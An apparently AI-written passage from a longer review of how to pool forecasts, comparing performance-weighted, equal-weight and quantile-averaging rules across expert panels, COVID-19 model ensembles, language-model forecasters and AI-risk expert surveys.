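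Stacking needs far more data than an expert panel usually provides. With ten experts, it would have to fit nine weights from only ten calibration questions, so the result would depend largely on luck. Stacking suits forecasters who regularly predict the same quantities, such as the teams that forecast flu hospitalisations in the United States each week.

Equal weights are hard to beat even in such settings, a pattern known as the forecast combination puzzle. Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization Using a Gibbs Posterior*, therefore start from a prior distribution over the weights, which can favour equal ones, and update it with past scores. A tuning parameter controls how much the scores count relative to the prior. For forecasts made over time, each past score loses 2% of its influence per week, so a score from 34 weeks ago counts about half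 as much as the latest one.

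## Do performance weights beat equal weights and quantile averaging in expert panels?

Performance weights beat equal weights in most of the panels where analysts have tested them, giving a much narrower pool that is slightly less accurate on new questions. Quantile averaging gives an equally narrow pool, but it is clearly miscalibrated in more than half of those panels. Quantile averaging does well with professional economic forecasters, who differ from the panels in several ways. Cooke, who invented the classical model, wrote or co-wrote most of the panel tests, but the data behind them are public.

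### Testing on the same questions

Colson and Cooke collected 33 studies that used the classical model from 2006 to March 2015, on subjects ranging from volcanoes to airport safety. Each panel had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 calibration questions. For each panel, Colson and Cooke compared a performance-weighted linear pool with an equal-weight one on the model's combined score, the accuracy score multiplied by the information score.

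Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. The exception was a study of grants for enrolling children in health insurance in Nebraska. The geometric mean of the combined score was 3.4 times as high with optimised performance weights as with equal weights. Using only the best-scoring expert gave 1.8 times the equal-weight score.

This test was in-sample, meaning the same questions were used to set the weights and evaluate the result. An analyst who tries every cut-off and keeps the one that does best on ten questions will usually see some gain even if the experts are equally skilled, because some will have done better by luck.

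### Testing on new questions

The answers to the target questions rarely arrive in time to test a pool, so researchers hold back some of the calibration questions instead. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would occur by chance 21% of the time. According to Colson and Cooke, Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage when they extended this test to 28 studies, but not when they extended it to 40. Colson and Cooke point to large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's results and those of the standard software.

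Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8, another gives it 0.2, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. Both experts did equally well, so a performance-weighted pool gives heads 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the other nine tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the pool gives heads 68% and the missing tail only 32%. Removing any toss shifts weight toward the expert who gave its outcome the lower probability. The objection is fair, but the example also shows a weakness of performance weights, since one question can change their ratio fourfold.

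Cooke (2008) responded to Clemen with a different test. He took the 13 panels with at least 16 calibration questions, split each panel's questions in half, and used each half to set the weights for the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of a panel's questions, scored the pool on the rest, and averaged the results over every possible split. A panel with ten questions has 45 such splits, each with two test questions. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies.

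| Performance weights against equal weights | In-sample, 33 studies | New questions, 33 studies | New questions, 49 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies won by performance weights | 32 | 26 | 42 |
| Typical ratio of combined scores | 3.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

If the two methods were equally good, the chance of winning 42 or more of 49 studies would be about 1 in 5 million, so the advantage on this measure is real, but it is less than half the size of the in-sample advantage.

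The advantage of performance weights comes entirely from narrower ranges. In the 49 studies, the average accuracy score on new questions was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Performance weights made up for their lower accuracy with higher information scores. Cooke and colleagues say that doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the width of a 90% interval.

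The combined score probably makes this trade look better than it is, because a test with two questions can hardly detect overconfidence. By a rough calculation, the expected accuracy score on two questions is 0.56 for a calibrated pool and 0.40 for a pool whose 90% intervals contain the answer only 70% of the time. The overconfident pool therefore gets the higher combined score if it is more than 1.4 times as informative.

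The Nebraska study may be an example. With all ten questions, optimisation gave one expert all the weight, although that expert's accuracy score was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the equal-weight pool. But in tests on pairs of held-back questions, performance weights scored 1.7 times as high as equal weights. This evidence supports performance weights for a client who will accept some loss of calibration for sharper forecasts, but supports them much less for a client who needs 90% intervals to contain the answer 90% of the time.

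### Quantile averaging in 49 panels

Cooke added quantile averaging to the comparison in 2022, using the same 49 studies, which included 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Only 140 of the experts (26%) had an accuracy score above 0.05, whereas about 95% of calibrated experts would. Low scores usually come from overconfidence, but bias can also cause them. In seven of the first 33 studies, even the most accurate expert scored below 0.05.

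| 49 studies | Quantile average | Performance weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy score | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Average information score | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Accuracy score below 0.05 | 28 studies | 3 studies | 2 studies |
| Accuracy score below 0.001 | 15 studies | 1 study | 1 study |
| Best combined score | 4 studies | 40 studies | 5 studies |

The figures for performance weights are in-sample, so they overstate how well that method performs. Quantile averaging and the equal-weight linear pool have no weights to fit, so the comparison between them is fair. Quantile averaging fails the 5% test in 28 studies, while the linear pool fails it in two. This is strong evidence that the linear pool is safer when most experts are overconfident.

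A high accuracy score doesn't show that the linear pool's ranges are the right width. A pool whose ranges capture all ten answers, evenly split around its medians, scores 0.55, while one that misses five of the ten scores about 0.01. With 20 questions, the pool that never misses still scores 0.24. The test therefore needs more questions to detect ranges that are too wide than ranges that are too narrow, which helps the linear pool.

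### Which pool has the best median?

Some clients want only a single number. The usual shortcut is to average the experts' medians, which gives the median of the quantile average. Cooke and colleagues compared this average with the medians of linear pools. They measured each forecast's relative error, which is its distance from the true value divided by the true value. The table gives the geometric mean of these errors.

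| Forecast | Typical relative error |
|---|---|
| Average of the experts' medians | 0.63 |
| Median of the equal-weight linear pool | 0.43 |
| Median of the pool with optimised global weights | 0.40 |
| Median of the pool with optimised item weights | 0.38 |
| Median of the pool with global weights and no cut-off | 0.37 |

Cooke and colleagues describe the gain from optimised item weights as a 65% improvement. The average of the medians has 1.65 times the error of the weighted pool, so the weighted pool's error is 39% smaller. Most of this reduction comes from linear pooling, because the equal-weight pool's error is already 32% below that of the averaged medians. Performance weights reduce the remaining error by about 12% in an in-sample comparison.

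One calibration question shows why averaging medians does so badly. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, while the medians of the equal-weight and performance-weighted pools were both close to 200. A few very high guesses can raise an average without moving the pool's median much.

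The comparison leaves out two simple methods, taking the median of the experts' medians and averaging the logarithms of those medians. Either would also limit the influence of very high guesses, so the linear pool's advantage over a sensible shortcut is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

### Are some experts really better?

Performance weights make sense only if differences in the experts' scores reflect lasting differences in skill. An expert might do badly on ten questions because of tiredness or an unlucky choice of questions. Cooke and colleagues tested for lasting differences by randomly reassigning the answers to each question among the panel members, so that each "scrambled expert" had a mixture of different people's answers. They did this 1,000 times for each study and compared the scrambled panels' scores with the real ones.

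If the differences between experts were due to chance, the real panel's average accuracy score should exceed 95% of the scrambled ones in about 2.5 of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Scrambling also reproduced the panels' worst scores less well than their best ones, so very poor performance seems to be the clearest sign of a lasting difference. The results suggest that chance might explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

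Cooke and colleagues also argue that this result counts against equal weights, because equal weights can be as good as performance weights only if experts don't differ. But even if experts differ in skill, ten questions may measure the differences so poorly that the estimated weights do no better than equal ones. The scrambling test shows that experts differ, but only the tests on new questions show whether the weights measure those differences well enough to beat equal weights.

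### Why quantile averaging did well with economists

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler reached a different conclusion about quantile averaging in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* They used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which a few dozen economists state the probabilities that US growth and inflation will fall within preset ranges. Quantile averaging did better than the linear pool, whether the linear pool was overconfident or underconfident. Taylor and Meng report that Busetti also found quantile averaging more accurate for quarterly growth and inflation, with each forecast weighted by its logarithmic score.

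The distance between the medians probably explains much of the conflict. Economists' medians tend to be close because they work from the same published statistics and can read each other's earlier forecasts. Suppose each forecaster states a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and their medians have a standard deviation of 0.4. The quantile average then has a standard deviation of 1 and the linear pool has 1.08, so the choice hardly affects the width. If the medians had a standard deviation of 3, the linear pool's would be 3.2, while the quantile average's would still be 1. In an extreme case from Cooke and colleagues, two experts state 90% intervals of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Their quantile average is 5 to 6, which neither expert thinks likely. Cooke and colleagues say such disagreements are not uncommon on expert panels.

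Quantile averaging doesn't always fail when experts disagree widely. Cooke compares two studies in which the experts' intervals often failed to overlap and the experts were about equally informative. The quantile average had an accuracy score of 0.45 in one study and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the other. In the second study, the true values happened to fall in the wrong places relative to the experts' ranges, which nobody could have known in advance.

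The better pooling method also depends on how overconfident the experts are. In the earlier example of two experts with separate knowledge, quantile averaging gave the right width when the experts were mildly overconfident, and the linear pool did so when they were more overconfident. Most members of the 49 panels seem to have been far more overconfident than the experts in that example. Economists in the survey forecast the same few quantities every quarter and soon learn the results, whereas panel members answer one-off questions and may never have stated a quantile before.

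The studies also measured success differently. Panels answer questions in different units, and Colson and Cooke argue that an error of a billion bacteria cannot be added to an error of 25 micrograms of nitrogen per litre. The classical model avoids this problem by ignoring the size of errors, so a near miss counts as much as a miss by a factor of ten. The CRPS would penalise a near miss only slightly, and would also penalise the linear pool for unnecessary width. Some of the quantile average's 28 failures might therefore look milder under the CRPS, but the large errors of the averaged medians suggest that many would not.

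Taylor and Meng recommend using past data to choose between the two rules. That is good advice for a survey with decades of results, but a new panel has only its calibration questions to test them on.

### Discussion with equal weights

Bolger and Rowe (2015) argued that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, because it is hard to construct a reliable and valid measure of expertise. Cooke (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, replied that they had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance in their evaluation. Those data do show that experts differ in performance. But Bolger and Rowe's concern that a good score on calibration questions may not carry over to the target questions remains, because the held-back questions used to test the weights are also calibration questions.

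*Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) tested performance weights on experts who had first discussed the questions. The 58 volunteers, in eight groups, forecast 13 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey of a reef would find. Each expert made a private estimate, saw the others' estimates, discussed them by email and then made a second private estimate. The researchers pooled the second estimates. An earlier analysis of the same exercise had found that the discussion and feedback improved the experts' judgments.

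For the median group, the accuracy score was 0.36 with equal weights and no higher with any version of performance weights. The pooled 90% intervals contained the true value 85% of the time either way. Optimised weights made the pool more informative, raising the information score from 1.14 to about 1.6. The median combined score rose from 0.41 with equal weights to 0.50 with optimised global weights and 0.60 with optimised item weights. These results are in-sample, so the gain would probably be smaller on new questions. For some groups, the optimised pool's single-number forecasts were less accurate than the median individual's.

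Quantile averaging was again overconfident, with a median accuracy score of 0.10 and 77% coverage. Its coverage was below that of the linear pools by only one question out of 13, but the gap widened when the researchers corrected for questions with a true value of zero. The classical model's software can count these as misses even when an expert's lower limit was zero. After the correction, coverage rose to 90% for most of the linear pools but stayed at about 76% for quantile averaging.

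The study supports equal weights in a linear pool when the experts can hold a discussion and calibration questions are hard to find. Hemming and colleagues had trouble writing questions that would be answered within three to six months, even though scientists monitor the reef closely. They conclude that performance weights can help but are not guaranteed to, and that whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on the decision.

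### What happens in small panels

Optimisation often gives one expert all the weight. In four of Colson and Cooke's nine panels with four or five experts, and in ten of their 24 larger panels, the optimised pool was simply the forecast of the expert with the best combined score. In the carp study, all the weight went to an expert who didn't have the best combined score. Recruiting more experts therefore doesn't prevent the pool from being one person's forecast.

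In eight of the nine small panels, performance weights still beat equal weights on held-back questions. This evidence is weak because these panels had seven to ten calibration questions, which left only one or two for each test.

Weights that fall on one expert can also be unstable. Cooke and colleagues took a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions and recalculated the weights for each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1. With slightly different questions, the forecast could have been based on a different expert. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that these tests validate the weighting method, not any particular set of weights.

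Relying on one expert can work well if that expert is very good. Across the 49 studies, the typical ratio of combined scores on new questions was 2.0 when the best expert got all the weight and 1.4 otherwise. The ratio was 2.1 when the best expert's accuracy score was above 0.5 and only 1.2 when it was lower. Weighting helps little if nobody on the panel does well on the calibration questions.

A more cautious analyst could drop only the clearly poor experts. The tests don't include dropping the worst experts and weighting the rest equally, but performance weights with no cut-off come close, because they give the worst experts almost no weight. Colson and Cooke's scores for the 33 studies imply that these weights typically give a combined score 1.7 times as high as equal weights, compared with 3.4 times for optimised weights. Both figures are in-sample, and luck probably inflates the optimised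 one more. Weights with no cut-off lost no accuracy in their medians, and they did clearly better than optimised weights in Calleo's simulations.

Keeping every expert in the pool sacrifices much more performance in some studies than in others. In the study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, equal weights had an accuracy score of 0.04. Performance weights with no cut-off raised it to 0.93, and optimisation added nothing. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) also lists a study of the risk of transmitting a virus through blood and tissue, with 14 experts and 15 questions. Keeping everyone in that study gave an accuracy score of 0.36 and an information score of 0.43. The best expert alone scored 0.83 and 1.41, and performance weights scored three times as high as equal weights on held-back questions. Dropping only the worst experts would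 have given up most of that gain. An analyst can judge which experts to drop better with 15 calibration questions than with ten, and a panel of five with ten questions should usually drop only experts whose scores are clearly poor.

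## Which pooling rules work for ensembles of models?

The median of the models' quantiles is the safest rule for an ensemble when nobody knows which models will do well next. Weights fitted to past scores help only if the same models keep doing well. Analysts have far more evidence about the skill of models than about the skill of expert panels. A panel answers ten or fifteen calibration questions once, but a model that forecasts deaths in 50 states at four horizons produces 200 scorable forecasts a week. An analyst can use these to fit weights and recalibrate the pool. However, a single epidemic wave drives many of those outcomes, and models often learn from the same data by similar methods, so their errors are correlated.

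### Means, medians and fitted weights in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

In April 2020 the COVID-19 Forecast Hub began combining forecasts of weekly deaths, and in July it added reported cases. Teams forecast one to four weeks ahead, submitting 23 quantiles for deaths and seven for cases, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention based its official forecasts on the pooled result. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes two years of experiments with the pooling rule. Every rule tested combines the models' values at each quantile level, which requires no assumptions about the shape of a model's distribution between its quantiles.

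The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub first averaged the models' quantiles, then switched to their median in July 2020 because models occasionally produced absurd forecasts. In February 2021, Ohio's data briefly showed a huge spike in deaths, and the models' forecasts for Ohio that week differed by several orders of magnitude. Within a week, officials had reassigned those deaths to earlier dates. One extreme forecast can distort the mean but barely changes the median. The two rules scored about the same in most weeks, but the mean occasionally failed badly. The median had better average and worst-case scores for most combinations of target and test period.

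Ray and colleagues also tested "trained" ensembles, which favour models with good records. Each week the trained ensemble took the ten models with the best interval scores over the previous 12 weeks. It expressed each model's score relative to a baseline that projects the latest figure forward, and set the weights in proportion to

exp(−θ × relative score).

If θ is 0, the ten models get equal weight. If θ is 5, a model with a relative score of 0.6 gets 4.5 times the weight of one with 0.9. The researchers chose θ each week to give the ensemble the best score over the same 12 weeks. They used only data available at the time, because later revisions would have given the trained ensembles an unfair advantage.

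During nine months of development, the trained ensembles beat the untrained ones. The researchers then fixed their settings on 3 May 2021 and ran a live test until March 2022. The trained ensembles did better for deaths but worse for cases, where their average interval score was worse than the untrained median's by about 2,000 to 2,400 cases per state forecast. In a parallel test on European countries, the trained ensembles did worse than the untrained median for both targets. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best overall left many countries with only a few forecasts.

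Deaths follow cases, so a model that uses reported cases can predict a change in the trend of deaths, and the models that did this well kept doing so. Cases have no leading indicator as clear. In July 2021, only one model in the Hub predicted rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. It then predicted continued growth as the wave faded, and had the worst score a few weeks later. The trained ensemble raised that model's weight just as its forecasts were getting worse, and much the same happened with another model in the Omicron wave.

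Limiting the weight of any one model reduced the damage. Looking back at the case forecasts, Ray and colleagues found that a limit of 20% or 30% gave the best scores. A limit of 10%, which gives the ten models equal weights, did not help. The Hub adopted the trained median for deaths in November 2021 and added a 30% limit in January 2022.

None of these choices corrected the width of the intervals. The ensembles' forecasts of deaths were reasonably well centred but too narrow, while their forecasts of cases tended to be too low. The 95% intervals from the median ensembles typically ranked near the middle of the individual models' intervals in width. This is expected because the median rule takes the middle value at each level, so the pool will be overconfident if most of the models are.

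A linear pool would have given wider intervals whenever the models disagreed, but the absurd forecasts would also have widened them. Removing those forecasts beforehand is risky, because the one model that predicted the Delta wave also looked like an outlier. The median is a sensible choice for a service that must publish every week, and the service can then widen the median's intervals using past errors.

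### Choosing a rule without past scores

Model projections often can't be checked against outcomes. A scenario projection estimates what would happen under assumptions such as a new vaccine or a school closure, and those assumptions rarely come true exactly. Howerton and colleagues argue that in such cases the analyst should choose a pooling rule based on why the models' projections differ. The linear pool suits differences that come from competing assumptions about how the disease works, and quantile averaging suits differences that resemble sampling error.

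They illustrated this by simulating an outbreak among 1,000 people. Four models assumed different transmission rates. In one version of the test, two of the models also assumed that immunity is permanent, and the other two assumed that it lasts 26 weeks on average. With permanent immunity, there can't be more than 1,000 cases in a year. With waning immunity, the disease either dies out after 500 to 1,000 cases or persists and causes 1,500 to 2,000.

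The linear pool kept both clusters. Quantile averaging moved the upper one to between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, a compromise between two theories. Only one of the models' assumptions about immunity could produce outcomes in that range, and it rarely did. The linear pool had the better CRPS for 84% of the simulated outcomes.

With the same models, quantile averaging did better than the linear pool for the peak number of weekly cases, but for only 54% of outcomes. This rose to 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates. Only the transmission rates mattered for the peak, because the largest wave came before immunity had time to wane. The choice of rule can therefore depend on the quantity being forecast as well as on the models, and a health agency might reasonably use a linear pool for total cases and quantile averaging for the peak.

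The researchers generated all the outcomes from assumptions that the models covered. In a real outbreak, every model may be wrong in the same way, and neither rule would allow for that.

Howerton and colleagues then added a fifth model with an unusually high transmission rate. Dropping the highest and lowest probabilities at each value improved the linear pool's forecast of the peak for 69% of outcomes. Such trimming is a reasonable precaution if the analyst suspects a technical error, but not if the outlier represents a serious scientific theory.

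Real outbreak models can disagree enough for the choice of pooling rule to affect decisions. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, the variation between models was at least as large as the variation within any one of them. An individual model's interquartile range tended to be less than half the aggregate's. For a county with 200 hospital beds, staying closed and a two-week intervention led to similar median peaks in hospital patients, but the chance of running out of beds was 11% for staying closed and 34% for the two-week intervention. That difference depends on the upper tail, so a pool that removed the disagreement between the models could have hidden much of it.

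### Averaged intervals can be too wide or too narrow

The Hub's intervals for deaths were too narrow, but pooled intervals can also be too wide. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *CALQA* that averaged interval endpoints from the M4 competition, a forecasting contest covering 100,000 time series, were mostly too wide. Comparisons of the linear pool and quantile averaging have given mixed results. According to Taylor and Meng, two studies of electricity prices found the linear pool more accurate, while a third found quantile averaging better because the linear pool was too wide. A study of wave heights found little difference.

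Averaged intervals can have the right width for individual outcomes but still fail for a group of them. Liu and colleagues averaged four models' 80% intervals for hourly electricity prices in Germany. The averaged intervals contained the price in 82% of hours, but they contained all 24 prices on only 30% of days. If the misses had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than 1% of days, so the misses clustered on the same days. An operator who needs the whole day's prices to stay within the forecast range can't rely on hourly coverage.

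Liu and colleagues correct this with split conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set the width. For each of 54 past days, the analyst calculates how much the average interval would have to widen, in units of a typical spread, to contain all 24 prices. The analyst then widens the next day's intervals by the 50th smallest of these 54 amounts. If the next day is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 55 days, there is at least a 50/55, or 91%, chance that all its prices fall within the widened intervals.

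This guarantee applies to weights chosen in advance. Analysts often try thousands of sets of weights and keep the one with the narrowest corrected interval, which tends to favour weights that happened to do well on the past data. In Liu and colleagues' tests, intervals from weights chosen this way covered 84% to 90% of new blocks of outcomes, against a target of 90%. Their main contribution is a faster search, which ranks 10,000 sets of weights from a stored summary and rechecks the best 100 against the full data. On five public datasets, it found weights about as good as those from a full search and was up to 59 times faster. The analyst still has to check the chosen weights' coverage on data not used to choose them.

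### Repeated runs and different language models

An ensemble of large language models may contain much less independent evidence than its size suggests. Asking one model the same question many times gives different answers, partly because it chooses its words at random and may search for different news. As with experts, averaging reduces this noise but not an error that every answer shares.

If errors shared by all of a model's runs account for 70% of its error variance, averaging ten runs removes only 27% of the variance. Averaging ten runs from each of two such models removes almost two-thirds if the models' errors are independent of each other. The spread of one model's runs is also a poor measure of uncertainty, because it reflects only the random variation between runs and not the shared errors.

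*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated runs, in which several language-model agents independently search the news and each give a probability for a yes/no question. A plain average of these probabilities was hard to beat. When a language model read all the forecasts and produced a final one, its forecast was substantially less accurate than the average because it gave too much weight to outlying opinions.

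A supervising agent did better than the average when its job was to look for points on which the agents disagreed, run new searches to settle them, and then give a forecast. It used the disagreement to find out what evidence was missing, which no formula can do from the probabilities alone.

The averages were also biased, because language models tended to hedge towards 50%, for example by giving 60% to an event whose true probability was 85%. More runs couldn't remove this bias, so the system finished by extremising its forecasts, moving them away from 50% by an amount fitted to past outcomes.

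Combining models helps more when their errors are less correlated. Suppose two similar models each have an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging them reduces the variance only to 0.95. Averaging two weaker models, each with an error variance of 1.44 but with a correlation of 0.3, gives a variance of 0.94, which is slightly better than the stronger pair.

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect on ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects forecasts of events before they happen. They arranged 70 forecasters, each a combination of model, prompt and information, into 16 groups with more than 1,000 shared yes/no questions in each. In every group, they found the forecaster with the best Brier score and tested pairs of weaker ones, 1,121 pairs in all. They fitted each pair's weights on separate data.

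In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one linear pool of two weaker models matched or beat the strongest model, and in all 16 at least one came within 5% of the strongest model's score. This doesn't show that a typical pair beats the strongest model, because each group had about 70 pairs. Recalibrating individual models couldn't generally explain the gains, and adding more models didn't consistently improve the pool.

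Larger ensembles add little partly because the models' forecasts are correlated. Aitchison and colleagues, cited by Peng and colleagues, found that forecasts from the leading models can be highly correlated, and that somewhat weaker but more diverse models can add substantial information. Some of the correlation comes from the information the models are given. Good Judgment, a company known for its human forecasters, reports in *Not So Fast* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown. If several models repeat the same price, their average will be close to that price.

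*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) compares language models with a recalibrated outside forecast on 4,974 questions. The best single language model had a Brier score of 0.095, and an optimised pool of language models improved this to 0.087. The outside forecast alone scored 0.076, and pools that combined it with the language models scored 0.073 to 0.074, an improvement of 2% to 4%. The language models added some information, but the simplest way to improve a pool of them was to include a more accurate source.

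### Intervals from language models

The studies above pool probabilities for yes/no questions. Evidence about language models' ranges for quantities is much thinner.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage. The models could search a collection of news articles from before the outcomes. Every model was overconfident, with coverage ranging from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the errors were normal, these intervals would have to be 1.3 to 1.9 times as wide to reach 90% coverage.

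Overconfidence grew with the size of the quantity. Most models' intervals covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers above 100,000. The models gave wider intervals when their estimates were less accurate, but not wide enough. Newer models generally had better coverage than their predecessors. These 11 are no longer the newest, so the exact figures may be out of date.

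Qin and Andriushchenko didn't pool the intervals, but we can calculate what pooling could achieve if there were many equally accurate models with unbiased normal errors and equally wide intervals.

| Coverage of each model's 90% intervals | Correlation between models' errors | Coverage of the quantile average | Coverage of the linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 0.5 | 92% | 98% |
| 79% | 0.9 | 81% | 85% |
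| 62% | 0.5 | 78% | 96% |
| 62% | 0.9 | 64% | 71% |

At a correlation of 0.5, quantile averaging gives intervals of about the right width for the better models, while the linear pool's intervals are too wide for both sets. At 0.9, neither rule widens the intervals enough, as with overconfident experts who share the same evidence. If leading language models are as highly correlated on quantities as they can be on yes/no questions, analysts will need to recalibrate the pooled intervals on past outcomes whichever rule they use.

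In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) compared pooling numerical estimates from repeated runs of one model with pooling estimates from different models. They ran 960 prompts on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, covering five rough-estimation puzzles and three disguised problems based on historical economic data. Both kinds of pooling reduced the error, measured as a percentage of the true value, by up to 37 percentage points for some combinations.

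The models also gave confidence intervals, and the correlation between the intervals' relative widths and the estimates' relative errors was between 0.24 and 0.57. An analyst could therefore give some extra weight to estimates with narrow intervals, but the correlation doesn't show that the intervals are wide enough. Eight problems are too few to choose between pooling rules.

### What carries over from yes/no questions

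| Study | Type of forecast | What the researchers pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | 7 or 23 quantiles | Epidemic models' quantiles |
| Liu and colleagues | Pairs of quantiles | Statistical models' interval endpoints |
| Peng and colleagues | Yes/no probabilities | Different language models |
| Alur and colleagues | Yes/no probabilities | Repeated runs |
| *When Do Language Models Add Value?* | Event probabilities | Language models and an outside forecast |
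| Brenne and Meske | Numerical estimates with intervals | Repeated runs and different models |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% intervals | Nothing |

Results for the linear pool carry over best, because it averages the models' probabilities at every threshold, and the CRPS adds up the Brier scores across all thresholds. If averaging two models improves their Brier scores at most thresholds, it will probably improve their CRPS too. But Peng and colleagues' fitted weights would need adjusting, because they don't have to add up to 1 and so could give a pooled distribution a total probability above or below 100%.

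The yes/no studies provide no evidence about quantile averaging, because the quantiles of a yes/no outcome are only ever 0 or 1.

A confidence correction that improves language models' yes/no forecasts may harm their interval forecasts. Alur and colleagues found that language models were too cautious about yes/no events, while Qin and Andriushchenko found that the models' intervals for quantities were too narrow. Correcting for caution would make those intervals narrower still. The two studies used different models and questions, so the contrast may not be general, but it is a good reason to fit the correction separately for each type of forecast.

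### How accurate are the newest language models?

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on yes/no questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The leading system, Cassi's, is an ensemble in which another language model reads the members' reasoning and then gives the final forecast.

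The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of newer questions. A live tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem and had nearly the same outcome. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The gap had been 20 points a year earlier.

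The team of all 274 bots did much worse, trailing the professionals by 12 points. Treating every member equally is therefore a poor rule when anyone can join an ensemble and many entrants are weak. Choosing a small group by past performance worked better here, as it did in forecasting COVID-19 deaths.

The best systems are mostly specialised ones that add searches and pooling to a general model. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated in November that general models were about six months behind them. A system that matches superforecasters may still not beat the market. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench, found that 442 entrants scored worse on market questions than the market price they were given, and that none reliably beat it.

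These rankings say little about intervals. ForecastBench's questions had yes/no answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions in autumn 2026.

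## Which pooling rule suits expert elicitations about AI risk?

An equally weighted linear pool is the best default for forecasts of AI risk, as long as the analyst also publishes the experts' separate answers. Experts on AI risk disagree widely and read much the same papers and news. There are few questions to test them on, and decisions based on their forecasts often depend on outcomes that most of them consider unlikely. The main survey projects instead lead with medians and use a linear pool to show disagreement. The two methods give quite different ranges, but neither could have corrected the main error in recent forecasts, which was that most people expected AI to advance more slowly than it did.

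### The same answers under two rules

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's panel (LEAP) of 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, who answer five or six questions a month. For most quantities, they give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. They can win prizes for accuracy, measured by pinball loss.

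LEAP's headline figures are medians across experts. "The median expert predicts 18%" means that 18% is the median of the experts' 50% quantiles. To show the full spread of opinion, the researchers also fit a distribution to each expert's answers, using a beta distribution if the quantity has both a lower and an upper limit and a gamma distribution if it has only one. They then mix these distributions in a linear pool. Averaged over all such questions, 49% of the pool's variance comes from the experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them.

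*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) also reports both summaries. Its survey asked economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and the public about the US economy. Some questions assumed "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

| Forecast, in % | Levels | Median of experts' quantiles | Linear pool |
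|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 25, 50, 75 | 8, 20, 35 | 6.9, 19.2, 46.2 |
| AI-discovered share of sales of new drugs, 2040 | 25, 50, 75 | 10, 25, 43 | 8.4, 22.8, 53.8 |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 25, 75 | 9, 28 | 7.3, 34.6 |
| Economists' GDP growth, rapid progress, 2025–29 | 10, 90 | 1.2, 5.5 | 1.2, 6.4 |

On the three LEAP questions, the linear pool's range is 38% to 46% wider. This is about what the variance split implies, because if half of the pool's variance is disagreement, its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4, times a typical expert's. Most of the extra width is at the upper end because the experts' answers are skewed. For self-driving trips, the middle expert's median was 20%, but a quarter of the experts gave a median of 40% or more.

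Karger and colleagues treat the medians as their main results because they regard each expert's percentile as a noisy estimate and expect the median to cancel the noise. Murphy and colleagues note that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated. Both are good reasons to use medians if the experts are calibrated and differ mainly because of noise.

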